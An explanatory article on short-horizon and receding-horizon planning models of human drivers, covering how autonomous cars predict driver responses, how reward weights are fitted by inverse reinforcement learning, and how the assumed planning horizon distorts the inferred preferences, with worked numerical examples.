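# Short-horizon and receding-horizon models of human drivers and collaborators

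## Why predict people as planners who look a short way ahead

Robots and autonomous cars use short-horizon models of human behaviour to predict what a nearby person will do in the next few moments. Such a model treats the person as a planner. It scores the courses of action open to the person over a short period and predicts one that scores well. Once the person has moved, the model repeats the calculation from the new situation. Published versions cover periods from a fifth of a second to about five seconds. Roboticists have worked on them since the mid-2010s, mostly for cars that share the road with human drivers, but also for robots that hand people objects or work beside them.

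Models of how drivers plan can help an autonomous car merge. Suppose the car's lane is about to end and the next lane is full of human drivers. In one common design, the software predicts where every other vehicle will be, often by assuming that each keeps its present speed, and looks for a path that avoids them all. Because these predictions ignore how drivers would react to the car, the software can't find a plan that would open a gap, and in dense traffic the car waits. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes how this leaves cars unable to merge on a highway or stuck at four-way stops. Human drivers merge by starting to move over, which prompts the driver behind to slow down. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) accounts for that reaction. Its software predicts how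 the other driver would respond to each manoeuvre the car might make, so the car can start to merge when the software predicts that the driver will slow down.

A prediction of this kind has to change whenever the car's own plan changes. Treating the other driver as someone who plans according to preferences makes this possible, because the driver's best plan changes with the situation, and engineers don't have to write a rule for every manoeuvre. But a car that counts on another driver to brake is in danger if the driver doesn't. In simulations from *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018), one planner that relied on the driver's response in this way merged too early and collided.

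### The vocabulary, worked through on one merge

A reward function is a formula that scores each moment of behaviour. In driving research it is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measured quantities. Each weight represents how much the driver is assumed to care about that feature. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral dissertation that describes the 2016 model at length, uses five features: closeness to the edge of the road, position relative to the middle of the lane, speed, heading, and closeness to the other car. Closeness can be measured in metres or as time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed. A car 20 metres ahead and travelling 4 metres per second slower has a time to collision of 5 seconds.

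Suppose an autonomous car is merging ahead of a driver in the neighbouring lane. The driver's reward depends on two features, and the numbers here are invented. The first feature is the square of the difference between actual and preferred speed, in metres per second, with a weight of −0.5. The second is closeness to the merging car on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of −5. If the driver holds speed, closeness rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.9 over three half-second steps. If the driver brakes, closeness stays at 0.1, but the driver's speed is 1 metre per second below the preferred speed in the first step and 2 below in the next two. The rewards are as follows.

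| Plan | First half-second | Second | Third | Total over 1 s | Total over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | −0.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −2.0 | −6.5 |
| Brake | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 | −6.0 |

The horizon is how far ahead a planner adds up reward, given in time steps and in seconds. With the same preferences, this driver does better to hold speed if the horizon is two steps (1 second) but to brake if it is three steps (1.5 seconds). A planner is myopic if it chooses what is best now, or over a very short horizon, without regard to later consequences.

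Receding-horizon planning, which engineers also call model predictive control, means planning a few steps ahead, carrying out only the first action, and then planning again from the new state. In the example, the driver would plan the next three half-seconds, follow that plan for one of them, and then replan using the merging car's new position. Replanning corrects for surprises, but every new plan looks the same distance ahead, so it still leaves out benefits that come later. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) describe a driver who moves into a slow, crowded left lane to pass a truck farther up the road. The move helps the driver eventually, but hardly within the fifth of a second over which their model added up reward.

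One remedy is to end a short plan with a terminal value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. Another way to handle the future is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.7 per half-second step, the 1.5-second totals in the example become about −3.8 for holding speed and −4.0 for braking, so the driver holds speed again despite looking just as far ahead as before. A discount factor and a short horizon can produce the same choice, but they are different assumptions. A horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond it, whereas discounting alone always leaves them some weight. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, which includes a highway driving game with 47 players. They used a discount factor of 0.99,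 and at the game's steps of 0.2 seconds, a reward a minute away would still count for about 5 per cent of its value if no horizon cut it off.

People do not pick the best plan every time, so most of these models make them noisily rational: they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward. Written out for a plan *u* with total reward *R*(*u*),

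P(*u*) = exp *R*(*u*) / Σ exp *R*(*u′*),

where the sum runs over all the plans available. For the driver above, a horizon of 1 second gives an 18 per cent chance of braking and a horizon of 1.5 seconds gives 62 per cent. An autonomous car deciding whether to merge would face quite different odds depending on which of the two its designers had assumed.

The weights are not known in advance, so researchers estimate them with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about how the person plans. They record people driving and search for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The result depends on the planning assumption because, as Kim and colleagues note, different pairs of reward function and planning process can generate the same behaviour. For example, a driver who brakes may be very cautious and short-sighted,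 or less cautious and looking farther ahead.

A driver model consists of a reward function, a model of vehicle motion and a planning rule. The planning rule must also specify how the driver reasons about the autonomous car. In the strict version, the driver and the car play a game in which each anticipates the other's anticipation. Dragan objects that this game is intractable to compute, that it usually has many equilibria with no way to tell which one the person is playing, and that people don't make everyday decisions this way. The usual substitute is the best response, which is the plan that maximises one agent's reward given a fixed plan for the other. The driver in the example was computing a best response to a merge already under way.

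### Two reasons for a short horizon

The first reason is that longer plans take more computation. A driving plan consists of a steering value and an acceleration value for every time step, so a 5-step plan contains 10 numbers and a 50-step plan contains 100. For each plan the autonomous car considers, the software must also solve the other driver's planning problem to find the response, and it must repeat all of this at every step while the traffic keeps moving. Fisac and colleagues' ordinary short-term planner planned 0.5 seconds ahead. When they extended this to 2 seconds and started the search from several different initial manoeuvres, it could no longer run in real time, and they found the calculation intractable beyond 2 seconds. They reached 5 seconds only with a separate long-term calculation that gave up realistic vehicle motion, using coarse half-second steps and letting cars take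 on any sideways speed, within a limit, in a single step.

The second reason is that people may plan only a little way ahead, in which case a model with a long horizon would predict them badly even with unlimited computing power. Kim and colleagues collect the evidence for this, from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on the limits of human calculation to experiments in which people planned less deeply under time pressure, or stopped exploring a line of action once it led through a large loss. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which people make a sequence of separate choices, so planning depth is counted in moves and can't be converted directly into seconds on a road.

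The early papers on cars justified a short horizon on computational grounds. Sadigh writes that planning over a shorter horizon reduces the computation required, and that a finite horizon suits the limited range of a car's sensors. In the dissertation, Sadigh also assumes that the driver knows what the autonomous car will do throughout the horizon, arguing that the horizon is short enough for a person to extrapolate the car's course. This argument concerns how well people foresee the car's movements and leaves open how far ahead they plan their own. Sadigh does give a psychological reason for replacing the two-player game with a best response, which is that people do not solve games in day-to-day tasks, but a best response can have any horizon.

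The psychological reason, the hypothesis that people are short-sighted, appeared early in work outside driving. Dragan describes handovers in which a person takes a mug from a robot in whatever grip is most comfortable at that moment, even if the person must then regrasp it to put it on a shelf. The robot uses this hypothesis to choose how to hold out the mug.

Whether the horizon should stay short depends on why it is short. If computing time is the only obstacle, a short horizon is a defect, and the whole calculation should look further ahead as hardware improves. Sadigh treats it more or less this way, listing a longer planning horizon among the method's requirements for use on the road. If people really are short-sighted, the driver's half of the calculation should stay short however fast the computer is, while the car's half can grow. The early driving model used the same number of steps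 for both halves, so it could not separate the two cases. Fisac and colleagues made a psychological claim that points away from short-sightedness. They argued that it is reasonable to model drivers as reasoning about the next few seconds of traffic, but without the fine detail of vehicle motion. They offered this as a plausible assumption and did not measure it.

### Where the pieces came from

Engineers described drivers as looking a short way ahead long before anyone learned a reward function from data. In preview models of steering, the driver responds to the upcoming road as well as to the car's present error. Fisac and colleagues cite two works on such models, Sheridan's *Three Models of Preview Control* (1966) and MacAdam's *Understanding and Modeling the Human Driver* (2003), to support the view that a planner can use a simplified model of how two cars interact over less than a second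 or so. But merging is hard because other drivers react to the merging car, and a model of steering along a known road leaves that out.

The method of planning a few steps, acting once and planning again came from control engineering, where it is called model predictive control and was standard well before researchers used it to model people. By 2007 Falcone and colleagues had applied it to steering autonomous vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning came from computer science. Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and Ziebart and colleagues added the exponential choice rule in 2008. In 2012 Levine and Koltun adapted it to continuous actions, such as steering, and to demonstrations that are only locally good. Sadigh and colleagues combined the two methods. They assumed that the human driver planned with the same kind of receding-horizon controller an engineer would put in the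 autonomous car, and they learned the human's reward from demonstrations.

### Published horizons in seconds

Papers often state a horizon as a number of steps, which means little unless the length of a step is known. Siebinga and colleagues took their five steps from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the 2016 work, and kept the number small so that the fitting stayed tractable. They took the length of each step from their data, drone footage of German highways at 25 frames a second. Their horizon was therefore 0.2 seconds, which nobody had proposed as an estimate of how far ahead drivers look. Fisac and colleagues also used five steps in their short-term planner, but each lasted 0.1 seconds, so their horizon was 0.5 seconds.

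The range that Kim and colleagues report also depends on the four horizons they chose, which were 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps. Their fitting procedure mixed these according to the traffic situation. The shortest was 2.4 seconds, so the procedure could not have identified a player who planned only half a second ahead.

The last column of the table gives the distance a car covers in each horizon at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the nominal highway speed in Fisac and colleagues' simulations. They say a typical lane change takes 1.5 seconds, so the two shortest horizons end well before the lane change is complete.

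| Work | What the horizon belongs to | Steps | Horizon | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siebinga and colleagues | Driver model tested on highway recordings | 5 × 0.04 s | 0.2 s | 6 m |
| Fisac and colleagues | Short-term planner | 5 × 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Fisac and colleagues | Same planner, extended for analysis | 20 × 0.1 s | 2 s | 60 m |
| Kim and colleagues | Players of a highway driving game | 12 to 24 × 0.2 s | 2.4 to 4.8 s | 72 to 144 m |
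| Fisac and colleagues | Long-term game with simplified motion | 10 × 0.5 s | 5 s | 150 m |

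## How the driver model makes a prediction and how its reward is fitted

In 2016 Sadigh and colleagues built a driver model that predicts the steering and acceleration a human driver will choose next from the current state of two cars. The software searches for the plan with the highest reward, using a reward function whose weights stay fixed during prediction. To fit the weights of that same function, it searches for the values that make a recorded plan most probable.

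### One prediction cycle

The cycle starts from the joint state, which describes both cars at once. In the simulator from Sadigh's dissertation, four numbers describe each car: two position coordinates (*x* and *y*), a heading (*ψ*) and a speed (*v*). The driver has two controls, steering (*u*₁) and acceleration (*u*₂). If *x* runs along the road and *y* across it, the car moves according to

d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *ψ*

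d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *ψ*

d*ψ*/d*t* = *v* *u*₁

d*v*/d*t* = *u*₂ − *μv*,

where *μ* is a friction coefficient. The equations treat the car as a point with a heading and leave out the tyres and suspension. Steering turns the heading, and the car then drifts sideways as it moves forward. Given both cars' controls at one step, the software uses these equations to calculate the joint state at the next.

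A car can move very little sideways within a short horizon. In the German highway recordings that Siebinga and colleagues used, the largest sideways acceleration was 1.63 metres per second squared. At that acceleration, a car moves about 20 centimetres sideways in half a second and about 3 centimetres in a fifth of a second. The driver's choice therefore depends on small differences in reward close to the car's present position.

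Five features score each step.

| Feature | Formula in the dissertation | What a sensible driver prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Road edge | *c*₁ exp(−*c*₂*d*²), with *d* the distance to the edge | A low value |
| Lane centre | The same shape, with *d* the distance to the middle of the lane | A high value |
| Speed | (*v* − *v*max)², with *v*max the speed limit | A low value |
| Heading | *β* · *n*, which compares the car's heading *β* with a vector *n* along the road | A high value |
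| Other car | A Gaussian over the distance between the cars, stretched along the other car's heading | A low value |

A Gaussian is a bell-shaped curve that falls smoothly from its centre. This slope partly makes up for a short horizon. If the penalty for closeness began only at contact, a planner with a half-second horizon would not react to the other car until half a second before the crash. A Gaussian penalty already changes with distance when the cars are many metres apart, so the planner can gain a little reward by slowing down early.

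The width of the Gaussian therefore matters, and the designers choose it by hand. When Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the model, they compared several widths on the first 15 lane changes in their data and got the best results with standard deviations of 15 and 20 metres along the road and 1.4 metres across it. They worked out that, with 1.4 metres, a car 2 metres wide in a 4-metre lane has to cross the lane marking before the penalty begins to count. Speed limits were not always available for the recordings, so they instead used the highest speed each driver reached as that driver's preferred speed.

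The total reward of a plan is the sum over the horizon,

*R*(*s*₀, *q*, *u*) = Σ *w* · *φ*(*s*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *u*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to *N*,

where *s*₀ is the present joint state, *q* is the autonomous car's plan, *u* is the driver's plan, *φ* is the list of features and *w* the list of weights. One cycle then runs as follows.

1. The software takes a candidate plan *q* for the autonomous car and treats it as settled for the next *N* steps.
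2. It starts with a guess at the driver's plan *u*, which consists of *N* steering values and *N* accelerations.
3. It uses the equations of motion to work out where both cars would be at every step, and adds up the reward.
4. It calculates how the total would change if each of the 2*N* numbers changed slightly, and adjusts them all in the direction that raises the total.
5. It repeats the calculation until no small adjustment helps. The result is the driver's best response to *q*.
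6. Both cars move for one step. The software discards the rest of the predicted plan, reads the new joint state and starts again.

Sadigh solves the combined problem of the car's plan and the driver's response with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses the slope of the reward and an estimate of its curvature from earlier steps. The method is fast, but it finds only the best plan near its starting point. If a driver could brake behind the merging car or accelerate past it, a search that starts with gentle braking will probably find the best way to brake, even if passing would score higher.

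Sadigh's formulas do not specify *N* or the length of a step. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* uses five steps, which total 0.2 or 0.5 seconds, depending on which of the step lengths given earlier is used. Both horizons are under one second, which Fisac and colleagues describe as typical of detailed short-term planners.

### Why the exact likelihood is out of reach

Sadigh fitted the weights to recordings of a single human driver in the simulator. The other cars were autonomous and followed routes computed in advance, so they did not react to the driver.

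The fit assumes that the driver is noisily rational. Because steering and acceleration can take any value in a range, the sum over plans becomes an integral:

*P*(*u* | *s*₀, *w*) = exp *R*(*u*) / ∫ exp *R*(*ũ*) d*ũ*.

Here *u* is the plan in the recording and *ũ* runs over every plan the driver could have chosen. Researchers call this the maximum-entropy model because, of all the distributions with the same average features, it requires the fewest assumptions about the driver.

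Because of the integral, weights that raise the reward of the recorded plan don't improve the fit if they raise the reward of every alternative by the same amount. But the integral also makes the fit hard to compute. If a program tried 20 values for each of the 10 numbers in a five-step plan, it would have to score 20¹⁰ plans, or about ten trillion, and score them again every time the weights changed.

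Dynamic programming avoids listing the plans by dividing the possible states into a grid and working backwards from the last step, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, tried this approach on a simulated robot arm and found it intractable for arms with more than two joints. The state of a two-jointed arm has four variables, and the combined state of two cars has eight.

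### Levine and Koltun's local approximation

Levine and Koltun solve the problem by looking only at plans close to the recorded one. Let *g* be the gradient of the summed reward with respect to the actions, that is, the list of its slopes as each action changes. Let *H* be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the slopes themselves change. For a plan that differs from the recorded plan by a small amount *δ*, the reward is approximately

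*R*(*u* + *δ*) ≈ *R*(*u*) + *δ*ᵀ*g* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*.

Completing the square gives

*δ*ᵀ*g* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* = ½ (*δ* + *H*⁻¹*g*)ᵀ *H* (*δ* + *H*⁻¹*g*) − ½ *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*.

Only the squared part still depends on *δ*, and its exponential is a Gaussian, whose integral has a known formula. With *d* action variables and |−*H*| for the determinant of −*H*, the normalising integral becomes

∫ exp *R*(*ũ*) d*ũ* ≈ exp *R*(*u*) · exp(−½ *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*) · (2π)^(*d*/2) · |−*H*|^(−½).

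The factor exp *R*(*u*) also appears in the numerator of the likelihood, so it cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

log *P* = ½ *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g* + ½ log |−*H*| − (*d*/2) log 2π.

The size of the gradient term, ½ *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*, is the reward the driver could have gained by switching to the best nearby plan, according to the approximation. The term is zero if no small change would have improved the driver's plan, and negative otherwise.

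If this were the only term, setting every weight to zero would give the best fit, because every plan would then earn the same reward and the recorded plan would be as good as any other. The curvature term, ½ log |−*H*|, prevents this. It is larger when the reward falls steeply around the recorded plan, so that few nearby plans are almost as good. The last term depends only on the number of actions, so it has no effect on the weights.

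An invented example with one action shows how the terms balance. The summed reward is −½*k*(*a* − *a*\*)², where *a* is the driver's acceleration, *a*\* is the best acceleration and *k* is the weight to be fitted. If the driver misses *a*\* by 0.5 m/s², the gradient term is −0.125*k* and the curvature term is ½ log *k*.

| Weight *k* | Gradient term | Curvature term | log *P*, including the constant |
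|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −1.04 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.73 |
| 16 | −2.00 | 1.39 | −1.53 |

The best weight is 4, one divided by the square of the miss. A driver who missed by only 0.25 would get a weight of 16. So the size of the fitted weights reflects how consistently the person drives as well as what they care about.

The fitting step assumes a driver who picks good plans more often than bad ones, but the prediction step always returns the single best plan. The model therefore treats a driver who usually leaves some room for error as one who maximizes the reward function exactly. Sadigh lists probabilistic prediction as one of the next steps for the method.

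#### The condition on the curvature

The formula works only if −*H* is positive definite, which means that the reward curves downwards in every direction around the recorded plan. If the reward curves upwards in some direction, the approximated reward grows without limit as plans move away in that direction, so the integral is infinite. The recorded plan then lies in a valley or on a saddle, and the reward doesn't account for why anyone would choose it. If the determinant of −*H* is negative, its logarithm is also undefined. A positive determinant doesn't guarantee that −*H* is positive definite, because the negative signs from two upward-curving directions cancel.

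Ordinary driving can break the condition, because Gaussian features curve downwards near their centre and upwards farther out. Siebinga and colleagues' lane feature is exp(−*cd*²), and they got their best results with *c* = 0.14. With that value, the curvature changes sign 1.89 metres from the middle of the lane, and the marking of a 4-metre lane is 2 metres from the middle. A driver crossing the marking is therefore at a low point in the lane reward between two lanes, where other parts of the reward have to outweigh the upward curve. The penalty for closeness has the opposite sign, so it curves upwards when the other car is near. On the highway recordings, the fit often failed because the determinant turned negative.

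Levine and Koltun avoid the problem at the start of the search by adding an artificial feature with no slope and a constant downward curve. They double its weight until every recorded plan satisfies the condition, then gradually reduce it to zero as the real weights improve. Reducing it too fast makes the calculation unstable. *irl.py*, a fitting script from Stanford's ILIAD laboratory, uses a simpler method. It subtracts 0.1 from each diagonal entry of *H* and never removes the correction, which amounts to keeping the artificial feature at a weight of 0.1. This stabilizes the calculation, but it also makes the preference for every plan look slightly sharper than the real features imply.

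The reward function in *irl.py* differs from its description. The loop over the fences at the road's edge adds the lane feature a second time where it should add the fence feature. This appears to be a mistake, and weights fitted with that version would not include the driver's dislike of the road's edge in the intended form.

#### What a local fit can and can't learn

Because the approximation covers only nearby plans, the driver's plan does not have to be the best overall. Levine and Koltun describe, for example, a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. They tested this in a simple navigation task with paths that small changes could not improve, although better paths existed elsewhere. Their method recovered a reward that led to the right behaviour, but the older maximum-entropy method did not, however many paths they gave it.

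However, the fit uses no information about the manoeuvres a driver rejected. If a driver yields to a merging car, the formula compares that way of yielding with slightly earlier or harder braking, but not with passing. The choice between yielding and passing may reveal more about how cautious the driver is. Partly for this reason, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model discrete decisions separately and use Levine and Koltun's formula for the continuous motion that follows a decision.

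Levine and Koltun also fitted a reward to people's driving in a simulator, using a more flexible form than a weighted sum. They used sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver, an evasive driver and a tailgater, and compared the resulting behaviour with recordings they had held back. The learned aggressive driver closely matched the person's speed, at 158.1 km/h against 158.2. The learned tailgater was much less accurate, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3, and was never just in front of another car, whereas the person was for 7 seconds.

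### Cutting the recordings into windows

The formula doesn't require a short horizon. Levine and Koltun treat each example as one plan from beginning to end, and their driving examples lasted 13 seconds. The time needed for the direct calculation grows with the cube of the plan's length. They also give a version whose running time grows only in proportion to the length, but it approximates the car's motion as linear around the recorded path.

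The short horizon comes from how later researchers prepare the data. *irl.py* cuts each recording into back-to-back windows of *T* steps, where *T* is the planning horizon of the modelled car. Each window starts from the recorded state of all the cars and contains all their recorded actions. The script then adjusts the weights to raise the likelihood of the modelled driver's actions, holding the other cars' movements fixed. Fitting therefore assumes, as prediction does, that the driver knows what the other cars are about to do.

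Siebinga and colleagues follow the same procedure and add up the log-likelihoods of the windows. The average vehicle in their data stays in view for 14.34 seconds, or about 70 separate plans of 0.2 seconds each.

The fit treats each of these plans as a separate decision and ignores anything that happens after the plan's window ends. In the merge worked through earlier, braking slowed the driver at first and helped only in the third half-second. With a window of two steps (1 second), braking scores −3.5 and holding speed scores −2.0, so braking looks like a mistake. The next window contains the third half-second, but it starts with the gap already open. All the plans compared there begin from that safe position, so none includes the near-collision the driver avoided. Because no window connects the braking with its benefit, the fit can only treat the braking as noise or change the weights until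 braking looks worthwhile within a second.

Within a five-step window, the formula includes the first action's effects over all five steps, the second's over four, and so on down to one step for the last, an average of three steps per action. In Siebinga and colleagues' windows, the last action's effects are counted for only 0.04 seconds.

In receding-horizon planning, by contrast, the driver makes a new five-step plan at every step and carries out only its first action, so every action is chosen by considering five steps of consequences. A fit that followed this rule exactly would start a new window at every step and score only the first action in each. Back-to-back windows instead assume that the driver carries out each plan in full before making another. The weights are therefore fitted under a more short-sighted planning rule than the one the model uses to make predictions.

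### Fitting whole trajectories

Other methods keep the recording in one piece, so they have to estimate the normalising integral over long trajectories. They do this in different ways.

*Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) replaces the integral with one trajectory. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as computing the best complete trajectory under the current weights, comparing its features with those of the recorded trajectory, and adjusting the weights to bring the two sets of features closer. Because the plan covers the whole trajectory, the fit can connect early braking with its later benefit. But every adjustment requires solving a full planning problem, which takes longer as the trajectory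 grows. A single best trajectory also doesn't show how many others would have been nearly as good, which Levine and Koltun's curvature term measures.

Wu and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over many sampled trajectories:

∫ exp *R*(*ξ̃*) d*ξ̃* ≈ Σ exp *R*(*τ*ₘ),

where *ξ̃* runs over all trajectories that share the recording's start and goal, and the *τ*ₘ are the samples. To produce the samples, the software first finds several collision-free paths and smooths them so that a car could follow them. It then combines each path with different speed profiles. Where two cars meet, it generates some profiles in which the driver yields and others in which the driver goes first. The fit therefore does compare yielding with passing, which the local approximation can't do. The samples tend to bunch together, so the software also evens them out across the range of feature values. Without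 that step, a manoeuvre could look likely merely because the sampler had produced many versions of it.

The weights then change in proportion to the difference between the recorded features and the samples' average features, where better-scoring samples count more toward the average. The samples don't depend on the weights, so the software generates them only once.

Wu and colleagues tested the three approaches on recordings of real traffic at roundabouts, with positions sampled every 0.1 seconds. One test used 113 drivers who crossed a roundabout freely, and the other used 233 drivers who merged while another car was already in it. The horizon was the whole recorded crossing in the first test and the whole interaction in the second. The errors below are average distances between the predicted and real trajectories, for recordings not used in the fit.

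| How the method estimates the integral | Error, free driving | Error, merging | Fitting time, free driving | Fitting time, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many sampled trajectories | 0.21 m | 0.066 m | 6 min | 5 min |
| Local approximation (Levine and Koltun) | 0.23 m | 0.14 m | 60 min | 90 min |
| One best trajectory (Kuderer and colleagues) | 0.29 m | 0.14 m | 1,800 min | 1,260 min |

Sampling helped most in the merging cases, where drivers had a real choice between manoeuvres. In free driving, the local approximation was almost as accurate as sampling. Wu and colleagues also report higher likelihoods for their method, but they calculated these over trajectories from their own sampler, which favours the method. They applied the local approximation to long trajectories, so the comparison does not show how a fit with short windows would have performed.

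A model fitted by sampling can also assign probabilities to whole manoeuvres. One driver in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has fitted weights that put speed above comfort, and the model gives a probability of nearly 75 per cent that this driver will move right to overtake. For another driver, who cares more about comfort, it gives a probability of 88 per cent to staying in the lane.

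The features in these methods may themselves include a short prediction. Wu and colleagues measure closeness as the smallest distance between two cars over the next second if both kept their speed. A planner with this feature would react to a car up to a second before the distance actually closed, even if it summed reward over only one step. Two models with the same stated horizon can therefore differ in how early they predict a driver will respond.

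### The case against long trajectories

Scoring a whole trajectory assumes that the driver chose it as a whole. For example, a recording may show a car waiting at a red light and moving off when the light turns green. The driver could not have planned the moment of departure, but a fit over the whole recording treats it as part of the plan. Using shorter windows reduces this problem but leaves out later consequences that the driver may have foreseen.

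Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, ran into this problem at the driverless-car company Motional. Their reward function chooses how the autonomous car itself should drive, and they fitted it to 1,360 hours of expert human driving. A search procedure proposes a set of candidate trajectories and a neural network gives each a score *z*. The probability of choosing a candidate has the familiar exponential form,

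*P*(*τ*\*) = exp *z*\* / Σ exp *z*ᵢ,

where *τ*\* is the candidate closest to what the expert did. Training raises the probability of that candidate.

The horizon affects what counts as "closest". Tomov and colleagues measure the difference in position and speed at points along the trajectory, and give later points exponentially less weight, partly because an expert's behaviour is more predictable in the short term. They also point out that the first part of a trajectory matters most for a car that keeps replanning, and that predictions of other cars are more accurate over that part. They found that training with longer trajectories and no such weighting could go wrong when the expert was responding to something unforeseeable, such as a light changing or the car in front starting to move.

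The researchers drove the resulting planner for more than 500 miles in and around Las Vegas, and it performed best overall of the planners they compared. They tested the complete system, including the search that proposes safe trajectories, so the result does not isolate the benefit of the weighting. The version they describe handles only lane following and keeping a distance from the car ahead.

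This weighting reduces the influence of later points when Tomov and colleagues decide which candidate the expert chose, but the chosen candidate's score can still depend on the whole trajectory. *Driving with Style* (2019), which also fits a reward by comparing trajectories from a planner, instead applies a discount factor to the reward itself, so the modelled driver cares less about what comes later.

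*Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model* (2022) estimates the horizon along with the reward. It tries horizons of 2, 3 and 4 seconds and keeps the one that makes the driver's recorded trajectory most likely. Repeating this over the recordings gives a distribution of horizons for the driver, and the model then predicts with a horizon that varies over time.

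## How the assumed horizon changes the reward that is inferred

Most of the fits described so far fix the horizon and adjust only the weights. If the assumed horizon is wrong, the weights shift to compensate. A small invented example shows how large the shift can be.

### One lane change behind a slow truck

A driver is behind a slow truck. Staying there costs one unit of speed loss per second. Changing lane costs the same speed loss for 2 seconds, plus three units of closeness per second for those 2 seconds, because another car is near. After that it costs nothing. The driver gives speed loss a weight *s* and closeness a weight *c*. Both count as costs here, so a larger weight means a stronger dislike. Over a horizon of *H* seconds, with *H* above 2, the totals are

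stay: *sH*

change lane: 2*s* + 6*c*.

Changing lane is cheaper if 2*s* + 6*c* < *sH*, which is the same as

*c*/*s* < (*H* − 2)/6.

Suppose an observer sees the driver change lane once. The lane change implies that *c*/*s* is below 1 if the observer assumes a horizon of 8 seconds, and below 1/6 if the assumed horizon is 3 seconds. With a horizon of 2 seconds or less, the plan ends before the driver gains anything. Both plans then have the same speed loss, and the lane change adds closeness. The driver would choose it only if *c* were negative, meaning that the driver likes being close to other cars. Siebinga and colleagues' horizon of 0.2 seconds is far below this limit, which may be one reason they learned low collision weights from real lane changes.

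The error can also go the other way. Suppose a driver plans 3 seconds ahead and has a *c*/*s* of 1/2. Since this is above 1/6, the driver stays behind the truck. An observer who assumes a horizon of 8 seconds concludes that *c*/*s* is above 1, more than twice its true value. The driver seems very cautious, but stayed because they did not look far enough ahead to see the benefit of moving.

With a noisily rational driver, the observer can use how often the driver changes lane. The probability is 1/(1 + exp(−*G*)), where *G* is the advantage of changing lane:

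*G* = *s*(*H* − 2) − 6*c*.

Suppose the observer fixes *s* at 1 and fits only *c*. If the assumed horizon is one second too long, the fitted *c* must rise by 1/6 to keep *G* the same. The table shows two drivers with the same weights but different horizons. For each driver, it also shows a fit that assumes the other driver's horizon. The last column is a case with no truck, so the driver loses nothing by staying, but the other car is still near.

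| | Horizon | *c* | Changes lane behind the truck | Changes lane with no truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted driver | 8 s | 0.5 | 95% | 5% |
| Fit that assumes 3 s | 3 s | −0.33 | 95% | 88% |
| Short-sighted driver | 3 s | 0.5 | 12% | 5% |
| Fit that assumes 8 s | 8 s | 1.33 | 12% | 0.03% |

Both fits exactly reproduce the driver's behaviour behind the truck. Without the truck, the fit that assumes a far-sighted driver predicts that the driver will usually pull in beside another car for no reason.

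### When more observations help

Recordings without a truck would rule out both false fits in the table, but not all others. Suppose the penalty for staying behind the truck is *v* units per second, with a higher *v* for a slower truck. The advantage of changing lane is then *sv*(*H* − 2) − 6*c*. An observer who watches the driver behind many different trucks can work out *c* and the product *s*(*H* − 2), but not *s* and *H* separately. For example, a driver with *s* = 1 and a horizon of 8 seconds behaves exactly like one with *s* = 6 and a horizon of 3 seconds.

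Lane changes of different durations would distinguish these two drivers. If *c* is 0.2 and the truck reduces the reward by one unit per second, both drivers make a 2-second lane change 99 per cent of the time. If the lane change takes 4 seconds, the 8-second planner makes it 83 per cent of the time and the 3-second planner 14 per cent. The horizon can therefore be recovered in some cases, provided the recordings include the right variety of situations and the model has few unknowns.

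In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the second condition and allow any reward function and any planner. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. They also assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, so further observation adds nothing. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is trivially true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

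Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner outputs the observed behaviour. In another, the planner is greedy (it maximises only the immediate reward), and the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do. For any sensible explanation, there is also another about as simple in which the person has the opposite preferences and plans to get as little reward as possible. This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

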